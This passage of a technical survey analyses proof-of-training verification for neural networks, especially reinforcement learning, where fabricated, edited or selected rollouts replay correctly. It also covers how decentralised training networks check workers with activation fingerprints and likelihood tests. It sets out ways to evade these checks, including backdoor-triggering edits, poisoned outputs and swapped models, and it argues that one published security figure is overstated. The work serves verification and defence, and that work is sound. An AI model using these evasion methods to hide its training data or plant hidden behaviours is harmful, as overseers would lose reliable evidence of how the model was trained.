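where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient for one example. Larger batches shrink the difference. So does a model that already handles both examples well, since their gradients are then close to zero. Suliman and colleagues found that the forging error followed the model's loss on the example. It was large early in training, when the model still had much to learn from that example.

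This makes it difficult to remove an example from a whole log, because it normally appears once in every epoch, including the early ones. However, the verifier has to rerun a step that used the example. When Kong and colleagues trained on the full MNIST dataset, the run took 12,000 steps over 20 epochs, so each image appeared in 20 steps. A verifier that reran a random 5% of the steps would miss all 20 about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, it would have to rerun about 14%.

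### How strict can the threshold be?

The honest error also depends on whether the verifier has the prover's hardware. When Suliman and colleagues trained LeNet on one type of graphics processor and reran it on another, the error rose from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$. They also tried switching off auto-tuning, which picks the fastest way to do each calculation and so changes the order of additions. This reduced the error to zero on the same type of processor, but the error across types was $10^{-6}$.

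So a verifier that calibrated its threshold on its own processor could reject an honest prover that used a different processor. If it raised the threshold to $10^{-6}$ to avoid this, it would accept deviations a hundred times larger than the noise on matching hardware. Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries, on the same architecture and dataset, had errors of about that size, although they used larger batches.

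Baluta and colleagues argue for an error threshold of zero. Computers are deterministic, so with the original hardware, software and random seeds, any difference must come from cheating. They also prove that existing forging methods cannot reach zero error. Suliman and colleagues accept a zero threshold for high-stakes cases such as medical models but consider it unrealistic where the original hardware is unavailable. Software like Gensyn's, which gives identical results on different processors, would largely remove that objection.

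If reruns match exactly, a forger needs a different batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues studied this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. They prove that two different single examples never have the same gradient. Batches leave more room. A batch of $b$ images with $d$ pixels each contains $db$ adjustable numbers, and infinitely many adjusted batches have the same gradient if

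$$db > d_1(d+b)$$

where $d_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For digits of 784 pixels and a layer of 100 units, the condition holds for batches of 115 images or more.

These solutions consist of arbitrary real numbers, but pixels have to be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that is also a set of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. A verifier that reruns training exactly therefore also has to check that every declared example is valid.

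### Inventing the checkpoints first, or the data first

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe two directions of forging in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. A reverse forger invents the checkpoints and then looks for data or settings that seem to explain them. Replacing batches in a genuine log is similar, except that the checkpoints are real. A forward forger chooses the data and the training program and then actually runs the training. The paper also distinguishes forgers who use suitable data but tamper with the training program from those who make up the data.

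| | Data from the right distribution, altered program | Made-up data |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | The program pulls the weights towards the stolen model | Set aside as pointless |
| **Reverse** | The learning rate is close to zero | The forger blends two models or trains backwards, without any data that would explain the checkpoints |

They set aside forward forging with made-up data because they are concerned with thieves, and a thief who makes up data and then trains on it saves nothing and adds a risk of discovery. But the method could be useful to a prover that is willing to do the training and wants to hide where the data came from. Suppose a company trains on a benchmark's test questions and declares that its staff wrote them as practice problems. Every step took place as recorded, so rerunning the steps confirms the record, even with a threshold of zero.

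Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computing, which would prove exactly which data went into a calculation, but they add that a company could still run the calculation on forged data. The verifier would also need some control over where the data comes from.

Chang and colleagues propose a defence for cases where privacy rules prevent the verifier from seeing the training data. The verifier uses the logged checkpoints and the training program to construct a small synthetic dataset on which training follows a similar path. It then trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on suitable test data. If the checkpoints came from genuine training, they should contain enough information about the real data for the new models to do well. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record gives the highest accuracy.

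In tests with three network architectures, the honest record always gave higher accuracy than the forged ones when the synthetic dataset was large enough (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100). The margin was smallest for forward forging in most cases. Accuracy from the honest record was 1.07 to 1.54 times that from a forward forgery, and up to 10.8 times that from a reverse forgery. With too few images, the method could pick the wrong claimant. In one case with 100 images, a forged record gave almost twice the accuracy of the honest one.

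The forward forgery in these tests used real images from the right dataset. The only deception was in its program, which included a term that pulled the weights towards the stolen model. Chang and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the program in executable form and cannot easily inspect it. A verifier that could read the source code might notice the term.

Their defence depends heavily on a known target distribution. The verifier needs test data from it, and the score measures only how well the reconstructed data matches it. If nobody can say independently what the training data should look like, the verifier has nothing to score the reconstructed data against. The method also ranks rival records without setting a minimum score, so a regulator examining one company would not know what to conclude from the result.

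### Testing whether the model remembers its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a version of the problem that Shavit had left open, in which the prover wants to hide its data and may use more compute than training took. The paper presents its tests as a starting point and does not prove that they solve the problem.

Their main test relies on the fact that language models briefly remember what they have just read. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorisation as

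$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a high value of $M$ means the model predicts $d$ better than comparable text it has not seen. In a training run of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, average memorisation of each data segment was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment, then slowly fell. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint shows signs of training on the declared data without rerunning any training. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

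Choi and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of false record.

A prover can join two runs by declaring the beginning of one and the end of the other, which hides whatever the second run learned before the join. The join causes a jump in the weights, which Jia and colleagues look for. It is also detectable through memorisation, because the model after the join shows no memorisation of the data declared before it.

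**Interpolated checkpoints.** To avoid the jump, the prover fills the gap with blends of the two models. Choi and colleagues could choose blends that kept the loss on held-out text perfectly smooth, but the blended checkpoints showed no special memorization of the data declared for them. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect this. A prover could train each blend briefly on its declared data, but this would add a large weight change that the verifier might notice.

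A prover may declare examples that it never trained on. To detect this, Choi and colleagues measure how much the model's memorisation of each declared example rose during a training segment, and count how many fall in the range of the lowest 10% of held-out examples. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in this range. If 5% of all declared examples do, the prover can have skipped at most about half of the declared examples. This upper limit does not prove that any were skipped, so the verifier has to rerun suspicious segments. For GPT-2, the limit was close to zero in honest segments and clearly higher when the prover had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

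Testing for memorisation cannot reveal undeclared added data, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. But training on extra data moves the weights further. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code from GitHub to one segment. In both cases the segment's weight change was unusually large, and rerunning the segment confirmed the difference. If the prover adds data to every segment, none stands out, but rerunning a few at random should reveal the additions.

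A prover can escape all these tests by adding a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment covered 1,000 steps of about 490,000 tokens, so even 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, or about 200 novels' worth of text. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or a small set of examples that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs. A prover could also leave out declared examples to make room for undeclared ones, so that the weights move by a normal amount, and the verifier would then have to notice the omission.

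The memory effect also varies between models. It was weak in a model with 70 million weights, especially near the end of training when the learning rate was low, and the test for omitted data gave no useful limit there. In a model with a billion weights, the effect remained clear until the end of training. This is encouraging for audits of large models, but Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and most of their runs used each text only once.

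### A data order that the prover cannot choose

The memorisation tests do not prevent a prover from designing data to fit a chosen sequence of checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues do not let the prover choose the order of the data. The prover hashes the entire dataset together with a number it chooses, and this hash is the seed for both the initial weights and the order of the examples. The number lets the prover run several experiments on the same data.

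A forger who wants an example to cause a particular update needs to know the model's weights when it trains on that example. Under this rule, the forger has to finalize all the examples before learning their order or the initial weights. Changing a single character of one example afterwards changes the seed, and therefore the whole order.

The rule also stops the forged logs of Thudi and Kong and their colleagues. If a company removes one person's record from the declared dataset, the rule requires a completely different order, and the old checkpoints do not fit it. The verifier can test this with little compute by comparing a checkpoint's memorisation of the examples assigned to the latest segment with its memorisation of examples picked at random from the whole dataset. If the declared order is genuine, more than half of the assigned examples should show an above-average rise in memorisation.

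Part of this defence rests on an informal argument by Choi and colleagues that a forger would need to try an unrealistic number of seeds to find initial weights that lead to the stolen model. They reason that a deep network can arrange its hidden units in a vast number of equivalent ways, and that different initial weights tend to lead to different arrangements. The argument fails for linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights wherever training starts.

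The order rule can also work when data arrives in instalments, if the prover computes a new seed for each instalment and the instalments are large enough that the prover cannot search through the possible orders. However, Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning.

### What the verifier has to know from outside the record

Since rerunning steps cannot establish that the data is what the prover says it is, the schemes described so far rely on external anchors, meaning facts or choices that the prover does not control:

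- **A dataset fixed beforehand.** In OVIG the customer publishes the data before training starts, and in the scheme of Choi and colleagues the seed depends on a hash of all the data. The prover then cannot alter examples to fit checkpoints it already has, as Zhang and colleagues did with images.
- **A known distribution.** Chang and colleagues need test data of the right kind to recognise an honest record, and Choi and colleagues need held-out text to measure memorisation. Without a known distribution, the verifier has no standard by which made-up data would look wrong.
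- **A data order that the prover did not choose.** This prevents the prover from picking or rearranging genuine examples so that their combined update matches a logged checkpoint.

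## What becomes easier when the prover generates the data?

When a model is supposed to train on its own outputs, a prover can train it on text from any source, claim that the policy wrote the text, and submit a record that passes every rerun. The record passes because training on that text really did produce each checkpoint from the previous one, and only the text's stated origin is false. A thief needs a record that ends at weights chosen in advance, and producing one is probably still about as hard as before. A dishonest prover also faces a new obstacle, because each declared rollout should be likely under the specific checkpoint that supposedly wrote it.

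### What happens to the outside anchors

Three recent systems for checking training rely on someone fixing the data beforehand. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose makers released the whole pretraining dataset and a hash for every step, so anyone can repeat any part of the run bit for bit. *SciCheck* (2026) checks deep-learning experiments by having the verifier rerun randomly drawn segments on the data named in the experiment's blueprint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits outsourced fine-tuning and has the client commit to the dataset before the provider starts.

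In reinforcement learning, the prover can still commit in advance to the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the reward program and the settings, but not to the rollouts, which do not exist until the policy of that step has run. At best, it can publish a hash of each batch as soon as the batch exists. Suppose an employee writes a text at 10:00, the prover publishes its hash at 10:01, and the model trains on it at 10:02. The hash proves that the text existed by 10:01 and has not changed since, but it does not show who or what wrote it.

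Such hashes still have some value because, as Fang and colleagues point out, they force a forger to create all the data before submitting the record, not just the data for the steps that the verifier picks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, suggests that the verifier could also supply a value that later outputs must depend on, which would prove that the prover produced them after receiving it. Together, the two measures confine the creation of each rollout to a short window of time, but a person or another model could still have written it within that window.

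Xia and colleagues also note that sealing any record prevents later edits but does not make its contents true. In one of their tests, the provider sealed a false report that the update at step 35 had a length of zero. The verifier recomputed the length from the sealed weights and data, got about 0.085, and rejected the record. A verifier has no comparable way to calculate from the update who wrote a text.

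The scheme of Choi and colleagues also prevents the prover from choosing the order of the training data. Baker and colleagues list random data order in a table of constraints that might rule out spoofs, but note that it is "not applicable to training in which the data is generated iteratively", such as online reinforcement learning. They make no such exception in the table for random initial weights, limits on computing power, reproducible activations or tests of memorisation.

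Choi and colleagues have a version of their rule for data that arrives in instalments, with a new random order for each one. R1-Zero's trainers generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which have far too many possible orders for a prover to search. But the rule works by preventing the forger from knowing the weights while it writes the data, and in reinforcement learning the prover must know the weights to sample at all. If the whole instalment goes into one update, its order makes no difference, because the update is a sum. If the trainer splits it into 16 updates, a random split hides only which of 16 slightly different policies will train on a given rollout.

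As a substitute, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the prover did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack. For ordinary data, the prover could point to a public dataset or name the third party that supplied it. For synthetic data, it could hand over the program that generated the data. They add that the verifier may have to audit this program, since synthetic data could also be produced maliciously. For a rollout, the program is the logged checkpoint plus the sampling software, and the verifier already has the checkpoint.

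This also changes the third anchor, a known distribution. Chang and colleagues' defence needs test data from that distribution, but nobody outside the run has a set of correct rollouts for step 5,000. The verifier can make one by sampling from the logged checkpoint, but the prover supplies that checkpoint, and it depends on earlier rollouts. If fabricated rollouts have been shifting the policy towards a certain style for a thousand steps, more text in that style will look normal.

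### Why rerunning the update cannot reveal a rollout's origin

Suppose that a training step takes the checkpoint $W_t$, the optimizer's state $s_t$ and a batch $B_t$, which contains the tokens of the rollouts, their advantages and the loss mask. The prover's machine computes

$$W_{t+1} = U(W_t, s_t, B_t) + z$$

where $U$ is the exact update and $z$ is rounding noise. The verifier starts from the same checkpoint with the same batch and gets

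$$W'_{t+1} = U(W_t, s_t, B_t) + z'$$

The reproduction error is therefore $\|z - z'\|$. The batch affects this error only by changing the size of the rounding noise, which depends on the numbers in the batch, regardless of how they were produced. So if the prover really trained on the declared tokens, with the declared advantages and settings, fabricated rollouts cause no excess error. Comparing checkpoints gives the verifier no evidence about how the rollouts were produced beyond what it could learn by reading them.

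A stricter threshold does not help, because a run on fabricated rollouts can be repeated as exactly as an honest one and would pass even with a threshold of zero. Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested bit for bit, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The required software settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length. Xia and colleagues likewise exclude harmful data that the parties committed to before training, and use it in their simulations only as a negative control.

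Liu and Sharma's guarantee has the same limit. They count a transition as invalid if the next weights and optimizer state differ from what the declared update gives for the committed batch. A run on fabricated rollouts contains no invalid transitions, and they prove that their verifier always accepts records with no invalid transitions. This would change if the declared update included the sampling, so that a replay had to regenerate the rollouts, but the verifier would then also need control over the random choices.

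Checking the rewards does not show that the policy chose the actions either. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an audit of reinforcement learning in which the verifier reruns the environment with the recorded actions and compares the resulting states and rewards with the log. The environment would respond the same way if a person had chosen an action instead of the policy. The system also traces each decision back to the rule behind it, but the paper states that this does not certify the original training process.

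The memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues check the weights for traces of the declared data, and training on fabricated rollouts leaves such traces. The traces are also harder to interpret in reinforcement learning. Rollouts with negative advantages become less probable after the update, so the test would have to reverse the sign of the expected effect for them. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that prompts the base model already handles well cause only weak updates. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the group leaves no trace unless the loss has another term, such as the KL penalty.

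In the terms of the previous section, the prover has forged forwards. It avoids the hard problem of reverse forging because it accepts whatever checkpoints the training produces. Choi and colleagues define a false record as one whose declared dataset differs from the true one. Here the two datasets match token for token, so this deception falls outside that definition.

When a prover misstates the origin of ordinary data, a verifier can ask for drafts, contracts or the writers' names. Even an honest prover has no such records for a rollout, because the model wrote it.

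This argument rests on the form of the update, not on an experiment. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published attack in which a prover that owns the policy spoofs a complete reinforcement-learning record. The closest work is *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which found that dishonest participants in shared GRPO training can corrupt a model by submitting poisoned outputs.

### Four kinds of dishonest rollout

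A prover can misstate the origin of a rollout in four ways. The first three rows of the table describe fabricated rollouts, and the last describes a selected rollout, in which every token is genuine.

| What the prover declares as an ordinary sample | Can it hide what the model learned from? | Can it support a claim to work never done? |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a person or copied from a document | Yes | Yes, because the prover skips the sampling |
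| A genuine sample with some tokens changed | Yes | Hardly, because the policy still had to write the sample |
| A sample from another model | Yes | Yes, if the other model needs less computation or belongs to someone else |
| A genuine sample kept for its content, with the rest discarded | Yes | No, because it takes more sampling than the record shows |

By recording **written or copied text** as the model's rollouts, a prover can disguise ordinary training as reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a rollout with an advantage of 1 contributes the same term, up to a constant factor, as an ordinary training step to predict that text. A company could therefore train on a pirated textbook and record the passages as successful answers. A state could use the same method to evade a rule about how much of its training may be reinforcement learning, which is one of Shavit's examples.

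However, the passages would be in plain view in the record. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether a particular text, such as a suspected textbook, was in the training data. Baker and colleagues also propose having a capable model inspect the data for signs of manipulation. A prover would have to reword the material to get past an exact search, and the verifier might still recognise its content.

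**Edited samples** suit a prover that wants to add something small, such as a fact, a slogan or a phrase that later triggers a hidden behaviour. The policy wrote most of the text, so only a few tokens may look out of place.

**Samples from another model** can serve either aim. A developer might hide that it trained its model on a competitor's outputs, in breach of the competitor's terms of use. A thief might use a stolen model to generate rollouts and train a public base model on them. The new model would have different weights but similar behaviour, and its training record would replay correctly and make that behaviour appear to have been learned independently. This resembles the distillation-based spoofing of Jia and colleagues. Whether it takes less computation than honest training depends on how quickly the new model learns from the stolen one's answers.

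Sampling a token takes about one forward pass and training on it takes the equivalent of about three, so a prover that gets its text without sampling saves only about a quarter of the operations. It may save a larger share of the time, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once.

The prover can save more compute with groups in which every answer gets the same reward. A prover paid per rollout could report thousands of groups in which all the answers are wrong. With no KL term, these groups do not change the weights, so the prover can skip sampling them and computing their gradients, and the rerun still matches. To avoid paying for made-up rollouts, the verifier would have to check that the policy produced them, or give no credit for groups that have no effect on training.

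**Selected samples** take extra work to produce, so they are useful only for hiding something. If one in 20 of the policy's answers praises a certain company, a prover that wants a group of 16 such answers must generate about 320 samples on average. The record contains only those 16, and the policy did generate all of them. Detecting the selection requires some control over which samples the prover was supposed to get.

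### Why reaching chosen weights stays hard

A thief who has stolen a model's final weights needs a training record that ends at exactly those weights. A prover that has published hashes of its checkpoints faces a similar constraint if it later wants to replace the data that led to them. Reinforcement learning gives both forgers more freedom, because they can write the rollouts and perhaps also choose the rewards. The estimates below come from the update formula and simple counting, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

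Let $g_i$ be the average direction in which rollout $i$ would move the weights to make its own tokens more probable. With plain gradient steps, the update from $n$ rollouts is

$$\Delta W = c \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{A}_i \, g_i$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage. Once the rollouts are fixed, the forger has only $n$ numbers left to adjust, so all the updates it can reach lie in a space of at most $n$ dimensions. The full space has $d$ dimensions, one for each weight. If the required update points in a direction unrelated to the rollouts, the share of its squared length that the forger can expect to reproduce is $n/d$.

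Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts. For a model with 7 billion weights, $n/d$ is about $7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the forger can match about 0.03% of the length of the required update. GRPO requires the advantages in each group to add up to zero, so a group of 16 provides at most 15 independent directions, and 32 groups provide at most 480 instead of 512. Common optimizers rescale each weight's update separately, which curves the set of reachable updates but gives the forger no more numbers to adjust.

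The forger can also change the text. Fang and colleagues argue that an input contains too few numbers to produce an arbitrary update, and this argument is stronger for text and large models than it was for images. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so 512 rollouts of 1,000 tokens carry at most about 8.5 million bits. Specifying an arbitrary update to 7 billion weights to within a tenth of the update's length takes about 23 billion bits. Changing the text can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates in one step.

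However, about 2,700 such steps would carry 23 billion bits, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Counting bits alone therefore does not rule out a series of rollouts that leads from the base model to a stolen one. The forger would still have to find that series, and Fang and colleagues failed in all their attempts to steer image classifiers towards stolen weights. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves for simple models, such as linear regression, that the examples that can imitate a given gradient, even approximately, form a very small set. Neither result covers language models that train on text the forger chooses.

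The verification threshold can undo much of this protection because reinforcement learning often uses very small steps. If a fixed threshold is larger than the step, the declared update can point anywhere and still pass. The relative threshold of Fang and colleagues prevents this by requiring the rerun to be within 60 degrees of the logged update. To get that close to an unrelated direction, a forger would need at least a quarter as many rollouts as the model has weights, or about 1.75 billion for the model above.

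A prover that wants to conceal one batch can declare another of the same kind, whose update already points in nearly the right direction. Ordinary training gives every example in a batch equal weight, but in reinforcement learning the prover could also adjust each example's advantage, which can be positive or negative, to reduce the mismatch. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. In tests by Suliman and colleagues, the error from replacing a single example could already fall within the rounding noise, so any further reduction matters. A verifier can remove most of the prover's freedom to adjust the advantages by recomputing the rewards with a program fixed beforehand, then recomputing the advantages from those rewards. Repeating the computation exactly would also remove the rounding noise that could hide a mismatch.

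Training only a small part of the model also weakens the protection. Su and colleagues trained about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. By the same count, one step with 512 rollouts of 1,000 tokens carries a tenth of the information needed to specify an update of that size, so ten steps might be enough in principle. Finding the right text could still be infeasible, but the margin of safety is much smaller than when the full model is trained.

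### A demand that ordinary data never faced

A rollout has to be probable under the model that generated it, whereas a newspaper article in a pretraining dataset need not be probable under the model about to train on it. The prover's record includes a claim that a particular checkpoint wrote the rollout with particular settings, and the verifier can load that checkpoint and compute the probability of every token. Baker and colleagues count inference among the workloads that a verifier can check by rerunning a random sample, and they think hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead. The verifier therefore loses the outside dataset but gains a new test, which it could run by checking the rollout's likelihood or repeating the sampling.

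The test also limits what a fabricated rollout can achieve. When the trainer reinforces a token with probability $p$, the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to $1 - p$, so a token with probability 0.01 gets 99 times the push of a token with probability 0.99. Text that the policy would almost certainly have written anyway therefore teaches it little, and text that teaches it something new in a few steps tends to contain tokens that are improbable under the logged checkpoint. To pass off a chemistry textbook as a rollout, for example, a prover needs the textbook's text to be probable under a model that does not know the chemistry.

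A patient prover can work around this by changing the model gradually. Honest reinforcement learning also changes a model greatly over thousands of small steps, by reinforcing outputs that the model was already fairly likely to produce. Each fabricated batch only has to be plausible for the current checkpoint, which the previous batches have already shifted. Another model trained from the same base may generate text that is also likely under the logged policy, and an edited sample may have only one or two unlikely tokens among hundreds. A selected rollout passes a test of its own probability as easily as an honest one because the logged policy generated it.

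## Can a verifier tell that the logged policy produced a rollout?

A verifier can check that a rollout is plausible output for the logged policy, but no test in current use proves that the policy generated it. Activation fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's internal values, show only that the right model processed the text at some point. Likelihood tests measure how probable the tokens are under the logged checkpoint. They can detect text from a clearly different source, but do much worse on short edits and on text from a model very similar to the policy.

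### Training with anonymous workers

Most of the practical evidence comes from decentralised training, in which strangers generate rollouts on their own machines, often for payment, and the trainer has no reason to trust them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the first run of this kind for a model with 32 billion weights. A trusted cluster computed the updates, and volunteers around the world generated the rollouts. Trusted validators checked a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool.

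Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a live network that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The network rewards workers for the number of valid rollouts they submit in each six-minute window. The reward grows with the fourth power of a worker's share, so doubling output brings 16 times the reward weight. The standard software on one A100 processor produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the most productive worker submitted more than 7,000. Most of that difference probably came from more hardware and better software, but a worker could also produce rollouts faster by secretly using a smaller model.

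A prover that skips sampling can avoid far more than a quarter of the operations if the run discards many samples. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation for generating rollouts as for training, partly because it kept sampling until it had a full batch of groups with mixed rewards.

The trainer gives these workers the policy, so the validator has a trustworthy copy to test their rollouts against. In a proof of learning, the prover supplies the checkpoints itself, so the verifier has no such copy. Results from decentralised training therefore probably overstate how well a verifier could tell which policy produced a rollout there.

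### How an activation fingerprint works

A language model computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them, at each token of a text it processes. Activations depend on the model's weights and on all the text so far, so another model computes different numbers. Jaghouar and colleagues report that a validator can compute the activations for a finished text up to 100 times faster than the worker generated the text.

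Storing the full lists would take a lot of space, and even an honest worker's list would never match the validator's exactly, because processors and software round differently. TOPLOC, the method used in INTELLECT-2, keeps only the largest activations. It stores them as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through one point for each activation, with the activation's place in the list as the horizontal coordinate and its value as the vertical one. The validator finds the largest activations in its own calculation and checks that the worker's curve gives nearly the same values at those places. The stored polynomial takes about 256 bytes for every 32 tokens, and computing it slowed generation in INTELLECT-2 by about 1%.

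Grail uses a smaller code of four bytes per token, called a sketch:

1. At each token the worker picks the 32 activations with the largest absolute values.
2. It rounds each one to a whole number $b_i$ between −15 and 15. The scale is logarithmic, because a few activations are far larger than the rest and a linear scale would spend most of its precision on them.
3. It multiplies each $b_i$ by a random whole number $r_i$ between −127 and 127, taken from a public source of randomness, and adds up the results:

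$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i \, b_i$$

4. The validator chooses some of the tokens, computes its own sketch $s'$ for each, and accepts if $s$ and $s'$ differ by no more than a tolerance. The tolerance is 50 at the start of the text and grows slowly, because rounding differences accumulate.

Suppose the sketch used three activations instead of 32, with rounded values of 14, −10 and 5 and random numbers of 100, −50 and 7. The sketch would be 1,400 + 500 + 35 = 1,935. If the validator's machine rounded the second activation to −9 instead, it would get 1,885. The difference of 50 just passes. If the second random number were −120, the same rounding difference would change the sketch by 120, and an honest worker would fail at that token.

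### Is a sketch as hard to guess as grail says?

Templar Research puts the security of the sketch at 148 bits, meaning that a worker who runs no model has a one in $2^{148}$ chance of passing by guessing. The largest possible sum is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, so a sketch can take 121,921 values, from −60,960 to 60,960. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them. A guess for one token would then succeed with probability 201/121,921, or 0.16%, and having to guess all 16 checked tokens gives about 148 bits.

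This calculation treats all the values as equally likely. A sum of 32 random terms, some positive and some negative, lands near zero far more often than near its limits, just as 32 coin tosses rarely all come up heads. A rough estimate, which is not Templar Research's own, allows for this. The random numbers have a standard deviation of about 73.6. If all 32 rounded activations have the maximum size of 15, which spreads the sums as widely as possible, the sketch has a standard deviation of

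$$15 \times 73.6 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 6{,}250$$

About 1.3% of sketches then lie within 100 of zero, eight times the share used in grail's figure. Over 16 tokens this gives about 100 bits, or about 86 if the rounded activations have a typical size of 8. Guessing is still far from practical in either case.

The network changed its sketch in April 2026. The old version matched the random numbers to the activations in order of size, so rounding could swap two activations of nearly equal size. The developer erfanMhi (2026) reports in *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* that the new version sorts the activations by their place in the list. It uses 16 activations instead of 32 and raises the basic tolerance from 30 to 6,000, following tests at 545 million token positions on six models and three types of processor.

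The same summary gives the chance of forging 32 sketches as about $10^{-167}$. That figure is consistent with sketches spread evenly over 2,147,483,647 values, the modulus listed in the network's code repository, one-covenant's *grail*. But if the activations and random numbers still have their old ranges, a sum of 16 terms cannot exceed 30,480 in either direction. A tolerance of 6,000 would then accept about a fifth of all possible sketches, and more after allowing for clustering. The chance of forging the new sketches would be much higher than the published figure, and the network would depend more on its other checks.

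### Why a fingerprint does not identify the writer

A dishonest worker has no need to guess, because it can run the correct model over a finished text and get a valid fingerprint, whoever wrote the text. It is the same fast calculation that the validator performs. Templar Research learned this from its own network, where it observed two kinds of manipulation that the fingerprint did not detect:

- Some workers generated the text with a smaller model and used the correct one only to process the result.
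- Some changed the first few tokens of an answer so that they contained a shortcut or the solution itself. The answers became much shorter, because the model no longer had to work through the problem.

The second kind can damage the model as well as cheat the payment scheme, since the trainer may reward the altered answers, much as in the poisoning attacks of *Hail to the Thief*. Grail also trains on rollouts while validators are still checking them, so a cheating worker can affect one window of training before the network bans it. Templar Research says this did not destabilise learning in its experiments.

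The fingerprint is even less informative when the prover trains its own model. Computing an update requires running the policy over every rollout in the batch, so a prover that trains on a fabricated rollout produces the activations needed for the fingerprint anyway. If the prover publishes the fingerprints along with the rollouts, a verifier can use them to check that the prover already had a model very close to the logged checkpoint at that time. This helps against a forger who invents the checkpoints later, but it doesn't establish whether the policy generated the rollouts.

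Generation and later processing round slightly differently, so the activations could in principle show which one took place. But the tolerance is meant to exclude such differences.

Checks on reported probabilities have the same gap. In *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), a method from the computing network Inference.net, the worker reports the most likely next tokens and their probabilities at each position. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A score of 1 means no visible difference, and the pass mark was 0.95. In a test with a 3-billion-weight model, honest workers scored above 0.999, workers who used a lower-precision copy scored about 0.15, and those who used a 1-billion-weight model scored about 0.006.

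Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to workers who switch to a cheaper model to generate text. The experiments support this for workers who report the cheaper model's probabilities. But a worker could run the correct model over the finished text and report those probabilities instead, and the comparison would not reveal the switch. The verifier also has to check whether the correct model would have chosen the worker's tokens.

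Grail's newer probability check also compares two calculations on the same text. It takes the relative difference between the worker's and the validator's probabilities at 32 positions and passes the rollout if the median difference is at most 10%. According to erfanMhi, the check failed no honest rollouts in 430,650 trials, and the largest honest median was 6.6%. This is good evidence that the check tolerates hardware differences. But according to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the network's guide for workers, one processor generates the text and another computes the probabilities and fingerprints, so even an honest worker calculates them in a separate pass over the text.

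### What the chosen tokens reveal

A likelihood test needs only the text, the checkpoint and the sampling settings from the prover. If the policy gives a token a probability of 1%, that token should appear about once in every 100 such situations. If such tokens appear much more often in a text, it probably came from another source.

Jaghouar and colleagues look at the distribution of the tokens' probabilities. In an honest rollout, most tokens have a probability close to 1, and the number of tokens falls steadily as the probability approaches 0. If a smaller model generated the text, a second peak appears near 0, because the smaller model sometimes picks a token to which the larger one assigns almost no probability.

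Templar Research describes the honest pattern differently. It found that large models often have two peaks even on their own output, and that text from smaller models tends to have a single peak near 0. The only point common to both accounts is that a swapped model adds improbable tokens. A verifier therefore can't treat two peaks as proof of cheating, and needs to measure what honest output from the logged policy looks like.

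Grail's developers tried several statistics, including the skewness of the distribution, and found most too noisy. The most reliable was the 10th percentile, the probability below which the least likely tenth of the tokens fall. They compute it for the whole rollout, to detect a swapped model, and again for its beginning alone, where workers had made their edits. In difficult cases they also use the median.

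This test sometimes fails honest rollouts, because some prompts and some random draws produce unusual text. Grail therefore treats a single failure as a warning, and bans the worker only if a large share of their sampled rollouts fail in the same window. That ban lasts about two hours. A failed fingerprint leads to an immediate ban, since Templar Research found essentially no false alarms with that test. But the fingerprint cannot identify the writer of a rollout, so Grail's evidence about the writer is only statistical.

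INTELLECT-2 also checks how each rollout ends, because a worker can save computation by stopping early. A rollout must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token whose probability is above 0.1. Without this threshold, a worker could stop anywhere by adding the token.

The limit of 0.1 will occasionally reject an honest rollout. If the policy gives the end token a probability of 1% at each of ten points, it will stop at one of them in almost 10% of rollouts, and the rule will reject those rollouts. The rule works well if the policy rarely stops where the end token has a probability below 0.1. A verifier can measure how often this happens by sampling from the checkpoint.

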